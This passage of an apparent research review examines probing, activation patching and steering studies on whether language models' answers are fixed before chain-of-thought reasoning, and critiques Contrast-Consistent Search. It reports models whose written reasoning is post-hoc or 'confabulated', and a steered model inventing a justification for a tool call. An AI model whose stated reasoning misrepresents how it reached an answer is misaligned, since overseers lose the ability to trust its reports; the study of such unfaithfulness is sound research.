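| Condition | Test | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy of a supervised probe for whether the requirement applies | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
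| Symmetry | Difference in the probe's accuracy with and without the requirement | At most 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing | Rank correlation between the probe's reading and the model's preference for the correct answer | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair | Change in that preference after patching, requirement present | Above 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair | The same change, requirement absent | Within 1 nat of zero | −0.84 | +0.03 |

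A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so an increase of 1 nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the shortcut by about 2.7. Both models passed the knowledge and symmetry tests and failed the routing test. Only Qwen3-14B passed the repair test. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that these models encode the requirement but don't reliably use it.

The probe read the hidden state at the last prompt token, so its results are evidence about the model's state before reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's accuracy was 94.5%, well above the model's own accuracy of about 76% on both versions. If the probe had detected an inferred requirement, this gap would be good evidence that the hidden state contains more information than the model uses to answer.

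But the probe only had to separate two sets of prompts, and the prompts in each pair were worded quite differently. In HOB's car-wash pair, one prompt is about washing the car before a road trip and the other is about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. When Li, Zhang and colleagues later audited 100 HOB pairs, only four met the standard for minimal pairs that they used for CORE-100. The two prompts in a pair differed in length by an average of 10.2 words.

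The probing study almost certainly used many of the same pairs as HOB, because the accuracy figures closely match. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, scored 79.2% with the requirement and 50.5% without it, compared with 80.8% and 51.9% on HOB as a whole.

Li, Krishnan and Padman report no lexical baseline, such as a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt or its length. They did keep all versions of a scenario together when dividing the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by matching a scenario to one from training. But it could still have relied on patterns of rewriting that recur across scenarios, such as replacing a job with something to pick up. The symmetry condition doesn't rule this out, because a probe that relied on such patterns could be equally accurate on both sets of prompts.

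The results by layer are mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, almost as high as its peak at layer 20. At such early layers, a model could represent the wording but probably hasn't inferred much about what the errand requires. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose more slowly, from 81.5% at layer 4 to 90% at layer 16 and 94.5% at layer 27. This later rise fits better with the probe detecting an inferred requirement, although a clearer representation of the wording could also produce it.

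CORE-100 would make a better test. Its edits are small and vary between scenarios, so a probe trained on scenarios about couches and lamps would get little help from the edited words when tested on car washes. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest probing and patching on such pairs as a next step.

### What routing and patching show

The routing condition is meant to test whether a higher probe reading goes with a stronger preference for the correct answer, but the correct answer changes between versions. Suppose a model uses the requirement perfectly and strongly prefers "drive" for the car wash and "walk" for the gift card. The probe reading is high for the first and low for the second, but the preference for the correct answer is equally strong in both, so the reading and the preference are uncorrelated.

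The low correlations of 0.125 and 0.224 may therefore be weak evidence about whether the models use the requirement. This objection holds only if the researchers scored each version against its own correct answer, which their averages suggest they did. Qwen3-14B's preference for the correct answer averaged +1.40 with the requirement and +1.66 without it. Comparing the probe's reading with the preference for "drive" over "walk" in every prompt would be a clearer test.

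The 0.30 threshold is also less decisive than the conclusion implies. Li, Krishnan and Padman write that both models stay below it at every layer, but the highest value they list for GPT-OSS-20B is 0.302.

The patching experiment changes the computation, so it could provide stronger evidence. For each scenario, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt that stated the requirement outright and inserted it into the run on the original prompt, at the layer where the probe was most accurate. In Qwen3-14B, the average preference for the correct answer rose from +1.40 to +7.78 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 590.

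The same state had a small effect on prompts without the requirement, lowering the preference for the correct answer from +1.66 to +0.82. If it had carried only a fixed instruction to answer "drive", it should also have pushed the gift-card prompt strongly towards the wrong answer. Later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens of the patched prompt, and in Qwen3-14B they may have combined information from those tokens with the patched state.

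Even so, the result doesn't show that the original state contained the requirement. The inserted state came from a prompt that stated the requirement, and by layer 27 it may also have included the resulting decision. As with patching in states from written reasoning, a large improvement could mean that the original run was missing something.

The word "repair" may also overstate the result. Qwen3-14B already preferred the correct answer on average before the patch, and the researchers report the average change over all 100 scenarios, not how many wrong answers became right. They mention a control that shuffles the inserted states between scenarios, but give no results for it. If the state from a couch problem shifted the car-wash answer just as much, the patch would be making the model favour the cautious action in general.

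The shift of −0.07 nats in GPT-OSS-20B is just as hard to interpret. Li, Krishnan and Padman take it to mean that the later layers don't read the requirement. But they measured the preference at the last prompt token, and GPT-OSS-20B normally writes reasoning before it answers. If neither answer was a likely next word at that point, a patch could change the model's eventual answer without changing the measured preference.

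### Conflicting results on prompts and thinking budgets

Li, Krishnan and Padman also tried to fix the failures with prompts that told models to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, break the goal into steps, or imagine that a key resource was missing. Accuracy barely improved when the requirement applied and fell steeply when it didn't. They concluded that such prompts make models cautious in both cases.

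The later study tested the same four approaches on CORE-100 and found that the first two caused almost none of this harm. The table compares the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the requirement is absent.

| Model | Step by step, HOB scenarios | Step by step, CORE-100 | Listing conditions, HOB scenarios | Listing conditions, CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −40.4 | −1.3 | −35.1 | +2.7 |
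| DeepSeek R1 | −56.9 | −1.3 | −53.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −46.8 | −0.3 | −44.7 | −4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −63.7 | +0.5 | −54.4 | +1.3 |

The studies agree that the prompts rarely help. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised selectivity by 0.041, the only statistically reliable improvement in 12 planned comparisons on CORE-100. The prompt to imagine a missing resource did serious harm in one case, lowering DeepSeek R1's accuracy by 31 points when the requirement was absent.

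Differences between the test problems can't fully explain the disagreement, because Li, Zhang and colleagues also report results for listing conditions on HOB itself. On prompts without the requirement, the instruction raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 58.9% to 70.9%, so its average accuracy with the instruction was at least 70.9%. According to the other study, the same kind of instruction cut its average accuracy on such prompts from 79.2% to about 34.5%. The smaller selection of 100 scenarios can't explain the gap, even if it left out only prompts that the model always got right.

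Scoring is a possible cause. In both studies, another language model judged the replies to HOB problems, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge can make serious errors. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies whose choices a simple program had already read. Given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, the judge agreed with the program every time. When they also gave it the requirement from the original version, it still agreed on all 360 replies where the requirement applied, but it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct replies to problems without the requirement. For example, a judge told that a drive-through requires a vehicle can apply that rule to a question where it no longer matters.

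This doesn't prove that the same error caused the steep falls. HOB's judge was a different model, Qwen3-32B, and its instructions for prompts without the requirement stated that the requirement had been removed. The models' starting accuracies on these prompts were between 50% and 87%, which also rules out an error that large in the first round of scoring. Li, Krishnan and Padman don't report whether the judge was also told about the removal when it scored the runs with added instructions.

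The results on thinking budgets give more direct grounds for doubt. The researchers limited how many tokens a model could spend on reasoning before it answered, trying four budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens. They report that turning on thinking made four models far too cautious at every budget. DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the requirement was absent fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%.

But the researchers note that DeepSeek R1 always writes out its reasoning and has no budget setting. The requested budget therefore had no effect on it, and its accuracy should have stayed near 76%. Instead, it fell by more than 55 points, which suggests that something else changed between the two sets of runs, such as the prompts or the scoring.

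The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 also contain an error. Its accuracy without the requirement is listed as 4%, 1%, 3% and −2% at the four budgets, and an accuracy can't be negative. The first two budgets were the same setting, because the researchers raised any request below 1,024 tokens to that minimum. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not retest thinking budgets, so no corrected figures are available. The CORE-100 results undermine the claim that step-by-step prompts make models cautious everywhere, and the DeepSeek R1 figures make the claim about thinking unreliable even without a retest.

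Li, Krishnan and Padman proposed that the prompts do harm by making models mention the requirement whether or not it applies. They counted a mention whenever a reply shared at least two content words with a description of the requirement. A reply that recommends walking to the car wash for the gift card could count just because it contains "car" and "wash". The high rates of mention, between 84% and 96%, may therefore be partly due to replies that repeat words from the question.

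The division of models into two kinds of failure also looks less secure. On the HOB scenarios, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B seemed to miss real requirements more often than they applied ones that weren't there, and the researchers treated the failed patch in the smaller model as the mechanism behind this pattern. On CORE-100, GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse. It missed 13% of real requirements and applied 24% of absent ones. GPT-OSS-20B was not tested on CORE-100, so it's unclear whether it would still miss real requirements more often on minimal pairs.

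## What is readable before reasoning begins, and what reasoning adds

The car-wash probe was meant to detect a requirement in the hidden state. Other probes use the hidden state from before reasoning begins to predict the answer the model will give after it has reasoned in writing. When such a probe succeeds, that does not necessarily mean the answer was already fixed and the reasoning changed nothing.

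Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes of this kind for five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four types of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as someone at Iwo Jima talking into an iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement about the order of three objects fits a set of clues.

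### Predicting the final answer

Each prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the hidden state at the final colon for 500 questions and calculated:

answer direction = average state before a final "yes" − average state before a final "no"

The probe predicts the model's eventual answer, because the states were grouped by the model's own final answers, whether right or wrong. "Yes" was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so the probe could not succeed just by predicting a letter.

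They then tested the probe on 500 new questions. They report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The accuracies in this table are averages over the five models, and the last two columns show the lowest and highest values for any model.

| Task | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy after reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Right answers that flipped when the reasoning was cut |
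|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often settle on an answer before they reason, but work out answers to logical deduction problems as they write. The second conclusion needs some qualification, because larger gains from reasoning did not always go with worse probes. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sport questions as on logical deduction, yet the sport probes were much better. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst.

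The number of steps each task takes may better explain the differences between tasks. A model can spot the iPhone at Iwo Jima from one association, but it has to combine several clues to put three objects in order. This would fit Kudo and colleagues' results on toy arithmetic, where values that took one calculation were easier to read before reasoning than values that took two or three.

For the last column, the researchers took 50 correct replies for each model and task, replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis and let the model finish. The answer flipped in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task. The two exceptions were both on the sport questions, where Gemma 2 9B flipped in 52% of cases and Qwen 2.5 1.5B in 32%.

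When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with an edited version that implied the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms flipped. Answers often changed from right to wrong, even though reasoning barely raised the models' average accuracy on this task.

### Steering towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the answer direction affects the reply by adding it to the hidden states while the model wrote, always to push the model away from an answer it had gotten right. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in random perpendicular directions. The random pushes also flipped answers, but levelled off at about 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. The difference was largest in the larger models.

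The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to defend a sentence about him. Another correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement. But many of the steered replies were incoherent. In a random sample of 200, a grading model marked 108 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow from the premises.

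The steering also left the pre-reasoning state unchanged. The researchers added the direction at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed the choice between "yes" and "no" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer. Changing only the state at the final colon would test more directly whether an early decision persists through the reasoning.

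### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on reasoning-trained models that had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply without one. Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both main models on both benchmarks. The AUC was lower about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The early predictions agreed with those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

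Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replies that it can't play music. With steering, it generates a justification for setting the volume to 100, then does so.

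Qwen3-4B was usually easier to steer when it reasoned first. On one benchmark, the strongest steering changed 62% of its decisions not to use a tool into tool calls when it reasoned, compared with 29% when it didn't. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the steering at every generated token, so a long chain of thought gave it more chances to work. That could explain the difference even if the decision is fixed before the reasoning starts.

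The decision may also be visible in the prompt. Some prompts in the first benchmark list no tools, and the second benchmark combines questions that need a tool with a separate set for which no listed tool is suitable. A probe could do well by detecting these features, even if the model hadn't yet decided.

### Which questions can show what reasoning adds?

Neither study shows what a model's pre-reasoning state contains when the model would fall for a trap if it answered at once but reaches the correct answer by reasoning. Both predict the model's final answer, which on most questions is probably also the one it would have given at once. For the bat-and-ball problem, there are four possible combinations.

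| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate answer right** | 5, then 5. A probe that finds 5 may only be reading the immediate answer. | 5, then 55. The reasoning spoiled a right answer. |
| **Immediate answer wrong** | 10, then 5. A probe that finds 5 has found a correct answer that the model would not have given at once. | 10, then 10. The reasoning didn't help, so it can't show where a correction comes from. |

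The useful cases are in the bottom left, where the answer goes from wrong to right. If the 5 is already readable before reasoning on these problems, the model had it but hadn't used it. If only the 10 is readable, the model probably worked out the 5 as it wrote. A 5 in the bottom-right cell would also be interesting, but it wouldn't explain what reasoning adds, since the model never used it.

An overall score can hide these cases. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions immediately and again after reasoning. It is right both times on 80, goes from right to wrong on 4, goes from wrong to right on 10, and is wrong both times on 6. A probe that reads only the immediate answer will match the final answer on 86 questions but miss all 10 that reasoning corrected.

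Published accuracies give a minimum size for the useful cell, because the questions on which the model is right both times cancel out:

final accuracy − immediate accuracy = share that go from wrong to right − share that go from right to wrong

For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, reasoning raised accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, so at least 11.8% of the questions went from wrong to right. The probe's AUC on this task rounded to 1.000, so it must have ranked nearly all of those questions correctly before the model reasoned about them. This is the best sign in either study that a correct final answer can be readable when the immediate answer is wrong.

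Two things weaken it. First, the immediate answers came from a different prompt, in which the four worked examples had no reasoning. When the researchers kept the full examples and cut only the model's own reasoning, 3 of the 50 right answers flipped, so the examples may have helped more than the model's own reasoning. Second, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if the answer-only prompt made the model say "no" too readily, the state could rank every question correctly while the model got many of them wrong.

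Replacing the model's reasoning with an ellipsis is another way to look for these cases. The researchers started from right answers to yes-or-no questions, so when an answer flips, the model was right with its reasoning and wrong without it. They don't report the probe's readings on the flipped questions, though, and the number of flips doesn't always fit the accuracies. Qwen 2.5 3B gained 10.8 points from reasoning on logical deduction, so at least 13% of its right answers should have flipped, but none of the 50 did. Gemma 2 9B's answer-only accuracy on sport allows at most 25% of its right answers to flip, but 52% did. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis is evidently not equivalent to asking for an immediate answer.

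Some studies count these cases without looking at hidden states. Zhao and colleagues did this for school science questions, and Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did something similar for competition mathematics in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They made two reasoning-trained models answer after the first stretch of their reasoning, which ended where the model wrote "Alternatively", and compared that answer with the final one. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first answer was wrong. The gap was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest.

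A wrong first step may itself lead the model to a wrong final answer, or it may just be a sign that the model finds the question hard. To separate the two, Liao and colleagues took correct solutions, changed the answer by 1 or 10, and gave them to the model as its own first step. The DeepSeek model still reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the first step was correct. So a written error itself makes the model less likely to answer correctly. An intuitive answer that exists only in the hidden state might be easier or harder to overcome than a written one.

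### Car-wash runs that ended in the right answer

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) provides a few readings from cases where the model probably went from a wrong answer to the right one. Qwen3-8B answered the car-wash question 210 times, under five system prompts and with its reasoning mode on or off. It recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, 10 times. Nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning on. Since the model nearly always answered "walk" with reasoning off, most of these nine runs would probably have given "walk" as an immediate answer.

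Jo read the hidden states with an *activation oracle*, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states inserted into it. Jo asked it whether the model was going to answer "walk" or "drive". In five of six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle answered "walk" for the state just before the model gave its answer. On unrelated prompts, the oracle answered "walk" only 17% of the time, so it had no general bias toward that word.

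Jo suggests that "walk" is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. This fits the idea that the correct answer isn't there at the start, but the oracle's reading is hard to trust. The model had already written its reasoning and was about to say "drive" at the point of the reading, so a good reading should probably have been "drive". Even when the inserted states included the stated answer, the oracle said "drive" in only three of the six runs.

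The oracle was also very sensitive to how Jo worded the question. For runs that ended in "walk", it identified the answer from states that included the answer in 11 of 16 cases when Jo named the two options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give. The five "walk" readings come from the end of the reasoning, so they don't show what the pre-reasoning state contained.

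### Patching reasoning into an immediate answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas patched states from written reasoning into answer-only runs on all 9,120 questions in their 25 tasks, whether or not the model answered correctly in either condition. The averages given earlier, 17% of states for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B, therefore combine all four cells of the table.

Those averages are also lower than the accuracy without a patch, which was 46% for Llama and 52% for Qwen, so inserting a state from a random point in the reasoning reduced accuracy on average. This is probably in part because a state from the middle of a sentence leads the model to continue that sentence, and the researchers counted a reply without an answer as a failure.

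Two arithmetic tasks come close to isolating the questions that a model gets wrong when it answers immediately but right when it reasons. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% for immediate answers to 85% with reasoning, so at least 76% of the questions went from wrong to right. On these problems, 26% of the patched states led to the correct answer. On a set of longer sums, where immediate answers were almost never right, 11% did.

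A patch can succeed even if the inserted state doesn't contain the answer. The model could write up to 400 tokens after each patch, so the patch may only have made it start working through the problem. Earlier work on GSM8K by the same group also suggests this, since states from early in the reasoning led to the correct answer more often than later ones. If the patches mainly carried a finished answer, the later states would probably do better.

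The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning state would produce the correct answer when patched. Its average AUC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. A control probe that could rely only on the state's position in the reasoning scored about 0.55, so position explains little of the probe's performance. Successful and unsuccessful states seem to differ, but all of them come from after the reasoning has begun.

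### A direction that leads to the right answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a separate direction for each question from its own successful and failed patches:

direction = average successful state − ½ × average failed state

They rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt to point in this direction, without changing its length. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, above the 69% and 77% that the models reached with a full chain of thought, and the replies averaged only 19 tokens. The researchers conclude that most questions have a direction that makes the model answer correctly from the answer-only prompt.

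Such a direction could exist even if the model's state wasn't already pointing partly towards it. Almost any short answer, including a wrong one, may well have a direction that makes the model give it. The method also needs the correct answer to decide which patches succeeded. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is C, the successful states are the ones that make the model reply C, and their average may mean little more than "reply C".

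This would explain some otherwise surprising results. Of the questions that each model got wrong both with and without reasoning, the directions corrected 64% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Averaging the directions over a whole task, which mixes questions with different answers, removed the benefit. One could test the explanation by averaging only over questions whose answer is C and applying the averaged direction to new questions. If the model then answered C whatever the question, the direction would just be selecting a letter.

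The explanation works less well for arithmetic, where the answers vary and the models wrote out some steps. Llama averaged 39 tokens on GSM8K after the rotation. On one problem, it answered 121 with the answer-only prompt, but after the rotation it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71", which is correct. But here too the rotation seems to have started a calculation, so the state may not have contained the 71 beforehand.

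Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict each question's direction from the answer-only prompt alone, but the predicted directions brought no improvement. If the model's state before reasoning already held the correct answer in an unused form, a predictor could have used it. A better predictor might still succeed, but for now this failure and the arithmetic results favour the view that the models compute the answer during reasoning, at least on tasks that need several steps.

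### How the readable answer changes during reasoning

If a model works out its answer as it writes, the answer should become easier to read along the way. Reasoning-trained models often reach several intermediate answers before they stop. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small probes to predict a related property, whether each of these answers was right.

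They also tried to predict this before a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters had written its answer, using competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through the reasoning that led to an answer, 69% halfway through and 79% at its best. Most of the improvement came in the first tenth and the last tenth.

The early gain could arise because the model has chosen a good approach or just because the problem is easy. These probes also predict whether an answer will be right, but not what it will be.

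The probes did not get steadily worse as the mathematics got harder. For the same model, the AUC at the end of each stretch was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, a much harder competition set. It was lowest, at 0.67, on a set of logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more mathematics than logic in training.

The success of probes for the answer itself seems to depend more on the problem's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's final answer can be readable well before its written reasoning reveals it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happened especially on easier tasks. This would make sense if the model can answer easy questions in a single pass but needs to write out intermediate results for hard ones.

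Li, Yang and colleagues checked nine models after each reasoning step to see whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In one example, a distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters had settled on its answer after the first step but kept writing.

The researchers describe 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, in which the model has already settled on an answer but keeps generating text anyway. But their definition covers any mismatch in which the answer's probability barely changes, including cases where it stays close to zero. If the model has already written the answer and is now explaining something else, the lens may give the answer a low score simply because it isn't the next word.

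Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category changed final accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, which is better evidence that some of the text is unnecessary. But models tended to gain more from reasoning where the two checks agreed less often. That is hard to explain if most disagreements come from models that already had the answer, since those models should gain little.

For trap problems, the main limitation is that the lens tracked only the correct answer. A low reading for 5 cents could mean that the model favoured 10 cents or that it had no answer yet. Tracking both answers from the last prompt token onward would show whether 5 replaces an early 10 or is the first answer to appear.

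### Reasoning-trained models and ordinary models

Reasoning-trained models might work out more of the answer in their written text than ordinary models do, because they are trained to imitate long chains of thought or rewarded for producing them. Cox and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-OSS-20B. Before reasoning, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other three tasks it was considerably lower than for the ordinary models. Steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms.

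This can't be true of every decision, because Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict, before the same model started to reason, whether it would call a tool. The kind of question therefore matters at least as much as the training. Whether a tool fits a request may be obvious from the prompt, while the order of three objects has to be worked out.

Comparing models with the same base is more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model with one fine-tuned on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH, their probes predicted the correctness of the final answer much better in the fine-tuned model. But long chains of thought often include explicit checks, so by the end the fine-tuned model may already have written that its answer works, and the better prediction could come from this extra text.

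Li, Yang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for Qwen2.5 models at three sizes. Agreement between the lens and the text was almost the same for the ordinary and distilled 7-billion-parameter models (72.4% and 71.9%). At 14 billion parameters, it was higher for the distilled model (55.7% against 50.1%), and at 32 billion it was lower (55.7% against 66.3%). These figures show no consistent effect of distillation on when a model settles on its answer.

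## Which answer label-free probes recover

Most of the probes described so far needed labels, either the correct answers or the answers the model later gave. A label-free probe needs neither, so something else has to determine which property it detects. On the bat-and-ball problem, it could mark either "5 cents" or "10 cents" as true.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

The best-known method is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A claim and its negation can't both be true, so CCS looks for a probe that classifies one as true and the other as false.

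The researcher writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", as in "Does the ball cost 5 cents? Yes" and "Does the ball cost 5 cents? No". The researcher then records the model's hidden state at the last token of each version. The most obvious difference between these states is the final word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

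A linear probe then converts each state into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, so the loss includes the right-hand term, which is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. Two values of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

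To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. For a linear probe, this comparison depends only on the difference between the two hidden states, so anything that contributes equally to both, such as the topic of the question, cancels out.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own immediate answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", were right 67.2% of the time, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. A CCS probe trained only on product reviews did about as well on the other datasets, so it had not just learned something specific to reviews.

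One test of CCS resembles a trap problem because it was designed to make the model answer wrongly. Researchers put a list of absurd answers before each question, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. This suggests that a hidden state can contain a better answer than the model gives. However, a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the absurd answers may have confused UnifiedQA without steering it towards false ones. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used hidden states from the part of the model that produces the output.

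These hidden states come after a proposed answer, which matters for trap problems. The model hasn't written any reasoning, but the researcher has already supplied the 5 cents. Checking that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10 is easier than finding the 5 cents. A probe might therefore mark the claim as true even if the model's hidden state before reasoning about the open question didn't contain that answer.

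### Two labellings with the same loss

Consistency doesn't distinguish the correct answer from the intuitive one. The table shows one probe that labels every correct answer true and another that labels every intuitive answer true.

| Claim | Truth labelling (p⁺, p⁻) | Intuition labelling (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The ball costs 10 cents | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
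| The ball costs 5 cents | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both probes are perfectly consistent and confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve this for any way of marking questions with 0 or 1. If a question's mark is h, the probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. This holds whether the marks record the truth, the intuitive answer or coin tosses.

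They also proved that any probe can be altered to give any other set of verdicts without changing its loss. The altered probe replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever a verdict needs to change. This works if the confidence term treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does in their corrected version.

These proofs don't show that training will find such a probe. With a few hundred training claims and thousands of hidden-state dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of those claims, but an arbitrary labelling won't carry over to new ones. A labelling carries over if the model represents the property behind it, and a model could well represent both truth and intuitive appeal. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS is unreliable on datasets that don't isolate a single feature that differs between a claim and its negation.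 A dataset that includes trap problems may have at least two such features, truth and intuitive appeal.

### How a small difference in salience decides the answer

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that doesn't use the loss. For each question, they subtracted the "No" state from the "Yes" state, after removing the averages. They then found the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most, and answered each question by whether its difference fell on the positive or negative side. This was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict, so the consistency requirement may contribute little.

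In this version, a feature's salience is how much variation it causes. To see how this affects trap problems, suppose there are 200 claims, half of them true. Twenty of the claims come from ten trap problems, each of which supplies one claim with the intuitive answer and one with the correct answer. On the other 180 claims, intuition and truth agree. Each claim's difference vector has an intuition part and a truth part, at right angles to each other. The intuition part is positive if the claim feels right and negative if it feels wrong, and the truth part is positive if the claim is true and negative if it is false.

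| | Intuition 1.2, truth 1.0 | Intuition 1.0, truth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top component | 0.78 intuition + 0.62 truth | 0.62 intuition + 0.78 truth |
| Score for an ordinary true claim | +1.56 | +1.56 |
| Score for "The ball costs 10 cents" | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Score for "The ball costs 5 cents" | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| Accuracy on all 200 claims | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 20 trap claims | 0% | 100% |

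For the 10-cent claim in the left-hand column, the intuition part adds 0.78 × 1.2 and the truth part subtracts 0.62 × 1.0, which leaves about 0.32. The top component mixes both features, but intuition is slightly stronger and so determines every verdict on the traps. This would hold even if the two directions overlapped, as validity and plausibility do in the syllogism studies. In a real model, noise would push some of these small scores across zero, so intuition would not determine every verdict.

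Both columns assume that the model represents the correct answer well enough for a supervised probe to recover it perfectly. A label-free probe that marks 10 cents as true is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a representation of the correct answer, 5 cents.

### Choosing the sign

Neither method determines which side of the probe means "true". Reversing every verdict changes neither the top component nor the corrected loss. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and kept the higher accuracy to simplify the evaluation. This does little harm on ordinary questions, because it uses the correct labels only to choose between two options.

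Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on trap problems. A probe that gives the intuitive answer on all 200 claims in the example is right about 180 of them, or 90%, but wrong about all 20 trap claims. Reversing its answers would lower its accuracy to 10%, so the researcher leaves them as they are. A probe that tracked the truth but made 20 scattered mistakes would also score 90%. Only a separate score for the trap claims would distinguish the two probes.

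The problem is worse if the set contains only trap problems, each with one intuitive claim and one correct claim. In the bat-and-ball problem, the truth labelling marks 5 cents true and 10 cents false, and the intuition labelling does the opposite. The labels are reversed in the same way for every pair, so a probe that follows intuition scores 0% with one sign and 100% with the other. A researcher who keeps the better score will report perfect accuracy for a probe that follows intuition.

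That 100% would show only that the hidden states separate the two kinds of claim. In the price problems, the probe might merely be separating smaller numbers from larger ones, because the correct price is always half the intuitive one.

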